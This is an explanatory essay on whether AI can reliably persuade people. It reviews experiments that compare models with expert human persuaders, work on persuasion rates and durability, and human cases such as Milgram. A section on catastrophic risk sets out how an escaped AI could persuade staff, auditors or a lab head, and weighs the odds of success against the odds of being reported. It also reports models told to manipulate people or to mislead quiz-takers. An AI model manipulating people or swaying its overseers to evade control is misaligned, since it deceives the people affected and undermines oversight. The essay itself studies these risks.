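# Can a superpersuasive AI reliably persuade individuals and groups?

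## What would it mean for an AI to persuade people reliably?

A superpersuasive AI is one that persuades clearly better than the best human persuaders across many settings. Nobody has shown that one exists. However, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that current models shift strangers' opinions further than champion debaters do in short text chats.

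The worry is older than those models. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a post that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", according to Lee's Fox News article *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (2023). Two years later Altman worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. In October 2026 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, said that a superintelligent AI might "one-shot" even him, which is gaming slang for beating an opponent with a single blow. He offered no evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026). Such remarks show little more than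 that people close to the technology take the possibility seriously.

An AI can persuade people reliably if it can pick a particular person or group and get them to do a particular thing. Most experiments so far have instead measured whether AI shifts opinions on average, or whether it shifts them further than a human would, and neither result establishes that ability.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

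Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, whether fair or unfair, without using force. It need not be deliberate. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) leave intent out of their definition because a system can persuade people of things its makers never intended. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022, after long conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA, that it was sentient. Google did not intend LaMDA to convince anyone of that. Such accidents count as persuasion, but we can learn little about reliability from them, because reliability requires a goal that a person or an AI chose beforehand.

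Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the target's own scrutiny. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, and finds problems with each. For instance, if manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips don't count, because the victim usually notices them.

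This dispute matters less for reliability than for ethics, because a target's compliance counts the same whether the AI used a sound argument or a lie. It matters more for defence, because fact-checking helps against lies but not against nagging.

The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A blackmailer, for example, makes refusal worse for the victim. Trade also changes a person's options, but by making agreement more attractive. *Coercive Wage Offers*, an essay on employment, reports that twentieth-century scholars mostly tied coercion to threats and held that offers cannot coerce, though some philosophers disagree.

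In practice the categories mix. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns AI agents steering one another, suggests that a threat may work better with a justification, which helps the target rationalise giving in. An AI with a bank account could pay people, and one with access to private emails could blackmail them. So even if there were a firm limit on what persuasion can do, an AI could get people to do more by other means.

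### Tiers of persuasive ability

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, offers a rough scale of persuasive ability. The scale starts with the median human and rises to the median professional doing their own job, such as a salesperson selling or a diplomat negotiating. The next level is the human peak, for which Linch's examples include Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation and Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. Superhuman persuasion means being meaningfully better than these people in several important respects.

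That definition does not require hypnosis. In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) says that superhuman persuasion does not require a "cognitive exploit", meaning an input that hijacks human thinking in the way malicious code hijacks a program. Linch's central examples are an AI substantially better than Clinton at politics or than Zhou at diplomacy. Someone can therefore doubt that such exploits exist and still expect superhuman persuasion.

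Linch's scale, however, ranks persuaders against each other and doesn't measure how often they succeed. Clinton won two presidential elections with less than half of the popular vote in each. An AI could be much more persuasive than Clinton and still fail to get most people to do most things they did not already want to do. An average person, meanwhile, can get directions from nearly any passer-by. We therefore can't infer a success rate from a persuader's place on the scale without specifying the request.

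### Why an average effect does not reveal reliability

Reliability is the probability that a given target carries out a given request when the AI tries to persuade them to. Experiments usually don't report this. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, asked people how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. People who talked with the AI ended up, on average, 13.9 percentage points closer to its side than a control group who chatted about a neutral topic.

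A mean shift of 14 points could mean that everyone moved 14 points, or that about one person in seven moved the full 100 and nobody else moved. It could also mean that 24% of people moved 75 points towards the AI's position, 20% took offence and moved 20 points away, and the rest did not move.

These possibilities have very different consequences once the AI wants someone to act. Suppose people will do what it asks only if their agreement rises above 80:

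- Everyone starts at 0 and moves 14 points. Nobody acts.
- Everyone starts at 0, and one person in seven moves 100 points. About 14% act.
- Everyone starts at 70 and moves 14 points. Everybody acts.

The same average effect can occur at any level of reliability, from zero to certainty. Real populations will be less clear-cut. The spread of individual answers can help us estimate reliability but cannot establish it, because no experiment can observe the same person both with and without the conversation.

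Economists have a measure that comes closer. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) defines the persuasion rate as the probability that people act if a message reaches them, given that they would not have acted otherwise. Call the share who act without the message p₀ and the share who act with it p₁. The average effect is p₁ − p₀, and the persuasion rate is

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

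The denominator leaves out the people who would have acted anyway. The formula assumes that the message puts nobody off. If the message does put some people off, the formula gives a minimum, as *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) shows.

If 40% of a town would sign a petition unprompted and 52% sign after talking with an AI, the average effect is 12 points and the persuasion rate is 12/60, or 20%. If 85% would have signed unprompted and 97% sign afterwards, the average effect is still 12 points, but the persuasion rate is 12/15, or 80%. Jun and Lee similarly point out that a small average effect can mean either that hardly anyone was open to persuasion or that plenty of people were but the message was poor.

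Even the persuasion rate is an average over many people, so a rate of 20% can mean different things. Perhaps each holdout has a 20% chance of giving in on any attempt. If the attempts are independent, the AI has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of persuading a given holdout within five attempts, and an 89% chance within ten. Or perhaps one holdout in five always gives in and the other four never do. Repeated attempts then don't help, and the AI has to find the people it can persuade. Jun and Lee (2018) reanalyzed earlier studies of persuasion in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* and found that its effects vary a great deal, which suggests that a single success rate describes people poorly.

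### What the probability depends on

The probability that an AI persuades its target depends on what it asks for, what protection the target has, and how much time and access the AI gets, so no single number describes how reliable AI persuasion is.

Requests differ enormously in what they cost the person who grants them:

| Request | Example | What the target stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| State a view | Move a slider in a survey | Nothing |
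| Make a small gesture | Sign an anonymous petition | A minute or two |
| Give up a little money | Donate part of a £1 bonus | Pence |
| Take a personal risk | Hand over a work password, move one's savings | A job, a lot of money |
| Do serious wrong | Break the law, injure someone | Liberty, self-respect |

Experiments on AI mostly stay in the top three rows, since researchers cannot ethically talk people into real harm. Even there, success with one request does not guarantee success with another. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India either talk with an AI or read static cards that also argued for one side. On public policy, the AI beat the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to sign petitions, with no detectable difference in donations. On health supplements, it beat them only at changing beliefs. On investments, it changed beliefs and got people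 to stake bonus money, but made no detectable difference to whether they asked to see a financial adviser, which seems to demand less of them. How much a request demands of people clearly isn't the only thing that makes it hard.

Persuasion also depends on how much the target thinks they are risking or giving up. Many engineers who would never knowingly sabotage their employer would install something that looked like a routine update. An AI that can disguise a request in the bottom row as one from the top therefore has a much easier job, which is one reason to include deception in the definition of persuasion.

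The target's protection also matters. A defence is anything that lowers the chance of persuasion, whether a personal trait, a learned skill, a tool or a rule. An unprotected person deals with the AI directly, with no training, warning, trusted adviser, checking procedure or second decision-maker. Even a brilliant physicist alone with a chatbot is unprotected, because the term describes a person's situation rather than their intelligence. A notice that the chatbot is trying to sell something would give the physicist one defence. An office worker who has had training on scams and can turn to a colleague has two. A finance officer may also have to ring the payee back on a known number and get a second signature, so an AI could fully persuade the officer and still not get any money moved. At the most protected extreme, an AI company could let its staff read a model's messages only after a filter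 has shortened them, log every exchange, and bar any individual from acting on one alone.

An AI's ability to persuade also depends on how much time it has and which channels it can use. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied were in text, between strangers, and lasted a median of 14 minutes. An AI companion may have months, know the person's history and speak with a voice they like. Burtell and Woodside cite company figures for Xiaoice, a companion chatbot from the 2010s, whose conversations averaged 23 turns a session, compared with nine for text chats between people. They argue that long one-to-one contact allows subtler kinds of persuasion. An AI that can also write to the target's friends, or choose what news the target sees, has still more ways to influence them.

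Limited access to people can just as easily prevent an AI from persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that logins and identity checks may keep even a very persuasive AI from reaching its intended audience. How long the effect must last depends on the request. Persuading someone to change their vote next month requires an effect that lasts until they vote, while getting them to reveal a password requires one that lasts only a minute.

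### Why reliability matters for catastrophic risk

Some researchers fear that a capable AI could acquire goals its makers did not intend and then escape their control. Even if it were confined to a chat window, it might persuade people to carry equipment out of a building or sign an order. Linch considers superhuman persuasion a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a nearer version of this risk, in which an AI sways the people who audit it. Linch also says persuasion could leave people with false beliefs just when they need to make good decisions about AI, or lock in preferences they would have dropped on reflection.

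How reliable the AI has to be depends on whom it needs to persuade. If any one of 500 employees will do, a 1% chance of persuading each is enough. Assuming the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. But employees who refuse may report the attempt. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being reported, the AI gets its first success before the first report only about one time in six, so failures may matter more than successes for an AI that has to stay hidden.

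If an AI needs to persuade a specific person, such as the head of a laboratory, it cannot make up for a low success rate by trying someone else. Leaders also seldom decide alone, so the AI may have to win over a board or a cabinet. It may not need to argue the merits with each member. In one of Linch's examples, each general joins a coup because he believes that all the others already have, and this belief becomes true if enough of them hold it.

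When an AI tries to persuade a whole public, its reliability with each individual may hardly matter. Suppose it reaches a fifth of the voters and raises support for its candidate by five percentage points among them. This shifts the total by one point, enough to decide a close election, even though the AI could not have predicted how any particular voter would behave.

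## How much can today's AI change one person's mind?

In a text conversation of about 15 minutes, the best current models move a stranger's stated opinion by 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale, more than champion debaters do. Models can also get people to sign petitions and give away small amounts of money. But most of the shift in opinion fades within months, and nearly all the evidence comes from paid participants who had little to lose by agreeing.

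In an influential early experiment in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people discuss conspiracy theories with GPT-4, then a leading model. The conversations durably reduced belief in theories ranging from faked moon landings to vaccine plots, according to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Across nine trials of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers typically spread around the average.) An AI arguing against conspiracy theories is usually right, but it may not need to be right to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models talked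 people into such theories.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do, but campaign advertisements have small effects. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is hard to say what would happen in a real campaign.

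### AI against expert persuaders

An AI that persuades better than an advertisement may still not persuade better than a skilled person. The most thorough comparison comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, which included 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data so that they could not choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

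In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy positions before and after a chat, without being told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The persuading models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They were told to supply plenty of information because earlier work had found that strategy the most effective.

The researchers took care to recruit strong human opponents and make them try. The baseline group was 132 ordinary online workers. To find especially persuasive people, the researchers had already run a separate four-round tournament in which 1,154 workers held 9,475 conversations, and 87 of the best went on to face the AI. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They voted on which policy positions to argue for, had three weeks' notice, and did about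 eight hours of paid research. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The debaters, the canvassers and the tournament's best performers all competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament performers also earned more per conversation the closer they came to matching the AI.

After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They then tried again on the same issues.

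| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The uncoached debaters were 4.6 points behind AI when its results are pooled across the three experiments, as in the table, and 6.0 points behind when only the first experiment, in which they took part, is used. Coaching may have helped a little, but the direct comparison of debaters before and after coaching shows a gain of only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

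No individual stood out either. The first two experiments yielded 318 estimates of personal skill, covering 275 people, with the coached debaters counted twice. The highest was 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI. This evidence is slightly weaker than it sounds, because a debater held only about 18 conversations on average before coaching, too few to measure one person's skill well. The statistical model therefore pulls each score towards the average for that person's group. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 scores beat AI's by a margin that would normally count as significant, but about 16 would have done so by luck if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI. So there is no sign of an exceptional persuader among the 275, though a sample this size could easily miss a talent as rare as Bill Clinton's. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians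 might do better.

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with the various kinds of human persuader. This is the most informative result about reliability, more so than the average shift, but the 48% is a raw share. It includes anyone who would have changed sides after a chat about an unrelated topic, and opponents who began just below the midpoint had to move only slightly to count as supporters. Even so, about half of the opponents who talked with AI still did not support the position, although they had nothing to lose by agreeing and no protection against persuasion.

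### Claim density and the sources of AI's advantage

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words at a time and took about a minute and a half. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a condition to the second experiment in which the AI had to write at human length and speed.

Delaying the replies was easy, but models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the instruction every day. Call the debaters' average length E, the model's average so far M, and the share of the data already collected p. The target for the next day was then

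(E − pM) / (1 − p).

Suppose the debaters average 50 words, and the model has averaged 60 by the halfway point. Its new target is (50 − 30) / 0.5, or 40 words, which brings the final average back to 50.

Under these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (margin of error about ±1.7). It did 4.2 points worse than AI without the limits, though its conversations had just as many turns.

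Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in one conversation. AI made about 37 claims when unrestricted and about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect any advantage for AI over humans. Participants' ratings also support this explanation. The limits lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only about half as much.

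This account is plausible but probably incomplete. The limits changed the length, the delay and the number of claims at once. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, from about three per conversation to between four and five, and they then tied with an AI that made 12. So either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or they had some other advantage that made up for making fewer. The experiments also do not establish why making more claims would persuade people more. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person cares about, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

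If the account is right, AI is more persuasive than the best humans only when the person it is trying to persuade will read several hundred words at a time. If that person allowed only short, slow messages, the AI would be no more persuasive than a coached debater, who is still fairly persuasive.

The idea of claim density grew out of an earlier, larger study of what makes some models more persuasive than others. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Post-training, which is further training after a model has learned to predict text, produced the biggest gains. Training on examples of persuasive conversations raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27%. These percentages are relative, so a 51% gain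 would turn a shift of 8 points into one of about 12.

Model size mattered less. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute of its study with several universities, compares two versions of one leading model released seven months apart. Their persuasiveness differed by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. Persuasion training also made a small, openly available model about as persuasive as much larger ones. Controlling the largest models may therefore not be enough to keep persuasive AI from people who would misuse it.

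Tailoring messages to what the AI knew about each person added less than one point. This matters because a reliable persuader has to succeed with a particular target. An AI that had known someone for years might gain more from tailoring.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI suggests that a model pushed to make more and more claims eventually runs out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

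### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment measured donations, because participants give up nothing by moving a slider. They received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

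The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, compared with a control group. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. Typing may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since they presumably hadn't raised the £824,297 that way, but the gap is still large.

The AI's lead over the canvassers would have looked smaller if the researchers had counted only whether people gave. The AI got 6 percentage points more people to donate than the canvassers did. Since nobody could give more than £1, those extra donors can account for at most 6p of the AI's 14.7p lead, and the rest must come from larger gifts. So the AI was better at getting willing donors to give more than at persuading people who would otherwise have refused, though persuading those people matters more for reliability.

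A similar pattern appears with petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked with models for an average of seven minutes about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 in the second, in March 2026.

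The second experiment compared eight strategies. The most successful let the model mix all the others freely, and raised signing by 23.7 points. Supplying information about the issue was the least successful, at 16.2 points, even though it was among the best at changing attitudes. More generally, the researchers found no correlation between how far a method changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced. This null result is tentative, because the experiments had only 15 and eight conditions, and the eight strategies produced such similar numbers of signatures that a correlation would have been hard to detect.

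More importantly, the AI increased signing mostly among people who already supported the petition, and made attitudes more favourable mostly among people who did not. A reliable persuader would have to get opponents to act, and there is much less evidence that AI can do this.

The share of a bonus that people donated also rose in the petition study, but by only 4.9 percentage points, compared with 21.3 in the Save the Children experiment. The AI's instructions in the petition study were to get a signature, and the donations were a by-product. How much money AI can persuade people to give evidently depends a great deal on the cause and on what the AI is instructed to do.

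Akbulut and colleagues provide something closer to a success rate. Their participants either talked with an AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read one-sided cards. The researchers counted how many people who began on the opposite side ended up on the side the AI or the cards had argued for. In some conversations, they gave the AI a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. In others, they told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

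| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The investment figures are the highest success rates in any of these studies. They are also the easiest to discount, because participants were dividing an imaginary sum between two invented funds they had just heard of, and few can have felt strongly about the choice. For health supplements, the AI did no better than the cards unless it was instructed to manipulate. That result may be due as much to the persuasiveness of the cards, which took the form of customer reviews, as to any weakness in the AI.

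When explicitly told to manipulate people, the AI used manipulative techniques in 30% of its messages on public policy, up from 9%, but this usually did not make it significantly more successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, while blaming or belittling an outside group was correlated with more. These correlations may not reflect the techniques' effects, since the AI may have tried fear and guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

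Success rates were lower when participants had to act. The researchers invented a petition, presented it as real, and asked participants to sign it. About 34% of those who read the cards about a policy agreed to sign in line with the argument, compared with 40% of those who talked with the manipulative AI. By the persuasion-rate formula, the AI persuaded (40 − 34) / (100 − 34), or about 9%, of the people whom the cards would not have persuaded. The cards were a demanding baseline because they were also trying to persuade. Results also differed between the three countries, with India differing the most.

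### Steering people to wrong answers

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so the experiments above cannot show whether AI talks people out of answers they would otherwise have got right. Liu and colleagues tested this with a quiz. Participants earned money for correct answers to two-option questions while a human or AI persuader tried to steer them by chat. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders also earned money for success, and participants knew that the advice might be unhelpful.

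When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, tried to get people to choose wrong answers on a quiz, they did so 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. Some of those answers would have been wrong anyway, since people who took the quiz alone scored 70.2%. Those Claude tried to mislead scored 55.1%, so it changed 15.1 of every 70.2 answers from right to wrong, a persuasion rate of about 22%. The rate for human persuaders was 11%. Both rates are minimums, since some people may have reacted against bad advice.

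A rate of 22% per question is well short of reliable. Repeated attempts in this study were not independent; if they had been, they would soon have made up for the low rate. Claude's lead over the humans was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question, while the humans were as persuasive at the end as at the start. After firmly resisting one of Claude's wrong answers, participants followed 60.5% of its later advice, compared with 72.6% otherwise, so they seem to have learned to trust it less.

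That should not reassure us much about an AI with a single goal. Claude had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, which repeatedly showed people that it was unreliable. An AI that chose when to mislead people could give good advice until the one occasion that mattered to its goal.

The study's results also depended heavily on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall, though it was better at misleading people. Liu and colleagues suspected that models persuade partly by sounding certain, because words such as "completely" and "totally" were associated with more compliance. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their own conversations and found that their AI used such words less than humans did, and that adjusting for them did not reduce its advantage. Sounding certain may help in a quiz, where participants have little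 else to go on, but it does not explain AI's lead over the debaters.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policies 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

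In earlier election experiments, which checked sooner, roughly a third of the shift remained after more than a month, according to a reader's summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. These results suggest that most of the effect fades within weeks or months and a small part lasts. The lasting part is useful evidence of real persuasion, since people who were only being polite to the researchers would have had little reason to keep it up for ten months.

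The decay hardly matters for a gift made on the spot, since Save the Children keeps the money even if the donor would not give again. To influence a decision some months away, an AI would have to talk to the person again closer to the time. Nobody has yet established whether repeated conversations would have a larger effect or whether people would grow tired of them, as they did in the quiz.

### What the experiments leave untested

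Participants in these experiments risked at most losing a few pounds and receiving emails asking for money. In the petition study, even those with a £2 or £4 bonus to give away gave only about 12p more on average after talking with the AI. We cannot extend these results to people who would lose a job or go to prison if they agreed. The AI's success rate might fall steadily as people have more to lose, or it might drop sharply once they start to take the request seriously. Finding out would require experiments that vary how much participants could lose, and it would be unethical to run them at the highest stakes.

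The participants were also willing to listen. They had signed up for a study, agreed to hold a conversation and, in the British experiments, earned about £12 an hour. Even those who initially opposed a policy heard the case for it. Outside a study, people who don't want to hear from an AI, or who suspect a trick, can stop reading. The 48% figure for converted opponents therefore describes people who disagreed but were prepared to listen. These experiments give little evidence about a security officer who has decided in advance to refuse.

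Only one substantial study has tested whether an AI can change someone's mind over a long relationship. Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built assistant and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of the assistants quietly argued against their user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation, which another group had at the end of the study, moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the survey had been a referendum on the payment, the open conversation would have changed about 21% of votes and the eight weeks of hints about 1%, which is within the margin of error.

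Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. Four in ten people with a persuading assistant never saw it mention basic income. But even those who saw it do so moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, and people whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. Participants also rated the persuading assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This is good evidence that an assistant dropping occasional hints persuades hardly anyone, but weaker evidence about a trusted companion that asks for something directly. The assistant was instructed to be subtle and to raise the subject at most once in a conversation, and participants had little chance to form a friendship with it in four weeks of paid tasks such as planning trips and checking facts. The open conversation was with a chatbot inside a survey, so the study did not test what happens when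 an AI that someone knows well openly tries to change their mind.

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes AISI experiments on longer relationships, in which people came to want more of an AI's companionship while enjoying it less. People became most attached to AI that sought a relationship moderately, rather than strongly. The experiments did not measure how much more people would do for an AI once they were attached to it.

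## How far can ordinary people be pushed by other people?

People have talked strangers into giving what looked like dangerous electric shocks, strip-searching their own employees, and leaving their careers for a new religion. Researchers cannot ethically have an AI make such requests, so the best evidence comes from humans persuading other humans. Someone with apparent authority can sometimes get more than half of people to do a single thing they find distressing, but even weeks or years of pressure permanently convert only a small minority.

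When a human persuader succeeds, it shows that people will sometimes do what was asked, but it does not prove that an AI could persuade them to do it, since many of these persuaders were in the room with their targets or controlled where they slept.

### Planting false memories

People risk little by believing something false about their own childhood, but they have to go against their own memory to do it. In a typical experiment, researchers ask a participant's relatives about real childhood events. They then interview the participant about several of these events and an invented one, such as getting lost in a shopping mall, which they say the relatives also reported. Over two or three interviews, they encourage the participant to try to remember.

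Brewin and Andrews (2016) reviewed these experiments in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* and found that 47% of participants developed some recollection of the invented event, but only 15% had what would probably count as a full memory. Several leading false-memory researchers objected, including Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), who argued in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* that the real figure is higher and that false memories become richer and more common with each interview.

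A pooled reanalysis has since narrowed the gap. Researchers rated 423 memory reports from earlier experiments by the same criteria and classed 22% as robust false memories and another 8.5% as partial ones, according to *False memories in forensic psychology*. Brewin and Andrews pointed out in *False Memories and Free Speech*, their reply to critics, that an early version of the reanalysis put 11% of reports in its strictest category and 9% in the next. The total of 20% is not far from their own 15%.

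Some of these memories may also be real, since children do get lost and their parents can forget it. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, a 2025 review, describes a reanalysis of one such experiment in which half of the people with full "false" memories recounted a similar event that may have happened to them. The success rate for a memory with no basis could therefore be well below 22%. Even if the true figure is 30%, an interviewer who needs one particular person to remember an invented event will usually fail.

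### Milgram's obedience experiments

A request to hurt a stranger is much more serious. In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, had volunteers test another man's memory and give him a stronger electric shock after each mistake. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. The generator had 30 switches, rising in steps of 15 volts to 450. When volunteers hesitated, the experimenter urged them on with four set phrases, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on".

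In the standard version, 25 of 40 volunteers (62.5%) pressed every switch and the other 15 refused at some point. Psychiatrists who read the plan had expected about one person in 800 to press them all, roughly a five-hundredth of the actual rate, according to *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014).

Milgram also ran a version in which the volunteers chose the voltage themselves, and only one in 40 went up to the maximum. If we treat that as the rate without persuasion, the persuasion rate in the standard version was (0.625 − 0.025) / (1 − 0.025), or about 62%. That is close to the best results in the AI experiments on imaginary investments, even though Milgram's request was far harder for most volunteers to carry out.

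The standard version was one of 23, however, and the others gave very different results:

| What was different | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person pressed the switches | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Nothing (standard version, victim shouts from next room) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Volunteer held the victim's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter left the room and gave a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
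| Two experimenters disagreed | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Victim was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow volunteers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Volunteer chose the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Haslam and colleagues pooled the 21 versions of Milgram's experiment in which full obedience meant giving the highest shock, and found that 323 of 740 people (43.6%) gave it. The rates for individual versions are rough because the groups were so small. When Milgram repeated one version with different actors, the rate fell from 65% to 50%.

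Most later researchers have stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts, to spare their participants. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, justified this by pointing out that 79% of Milgram's volunteers who went past that point continued to the end. Burger's 70 participants obeyed only slightly less often than Milgram's had. In Poland, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, got 36 of 40 people (90%) to press all ten switches. Among people who had first spent about eight minutes teaching the victim, 31 of 40 (77.5%) did so, though that difference could be due to chance. The Polish researchers left out the victim's demand to be let go, which must have made it easier to continue, but they also told people at least three times that they could leave and keep their pay. According to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous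 Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*, 80% of contestants on a French game show with a similar set-up gave the maximum shock.

The most serious criticism is that many of Milgram's volunteers realized the shocks were fake. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues analyzed 656 questionnaires that volunteers had filled in afterwards. Those who believed the victim was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter, according to *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019). The researchers' paper, *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reports that in 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, those who fully believed this gave lower shocks on average than the others. In interviews straight after the experiment, most of the obedient volunteers explained that they had not thought they were really harming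 anyone.

But people who have just pressed a switch marked as dangerous have an obvious motive to say they never believed the shocks were real. Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) argue in *True believers* that disbelief cannot easily explain the volunteers' behaviour or the many replications. Caspar (2021) reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that only 27 of about 800 volunteers (3.3%) disobeyed orders to give real shocks. Those shocks were mild, and much less harmful than the ones Milgram's volunteers thought they were giving, if they believed him. Disbelief probably inflated Milgram's figures, perhaps by a lot, but people also obey when the pain is real.

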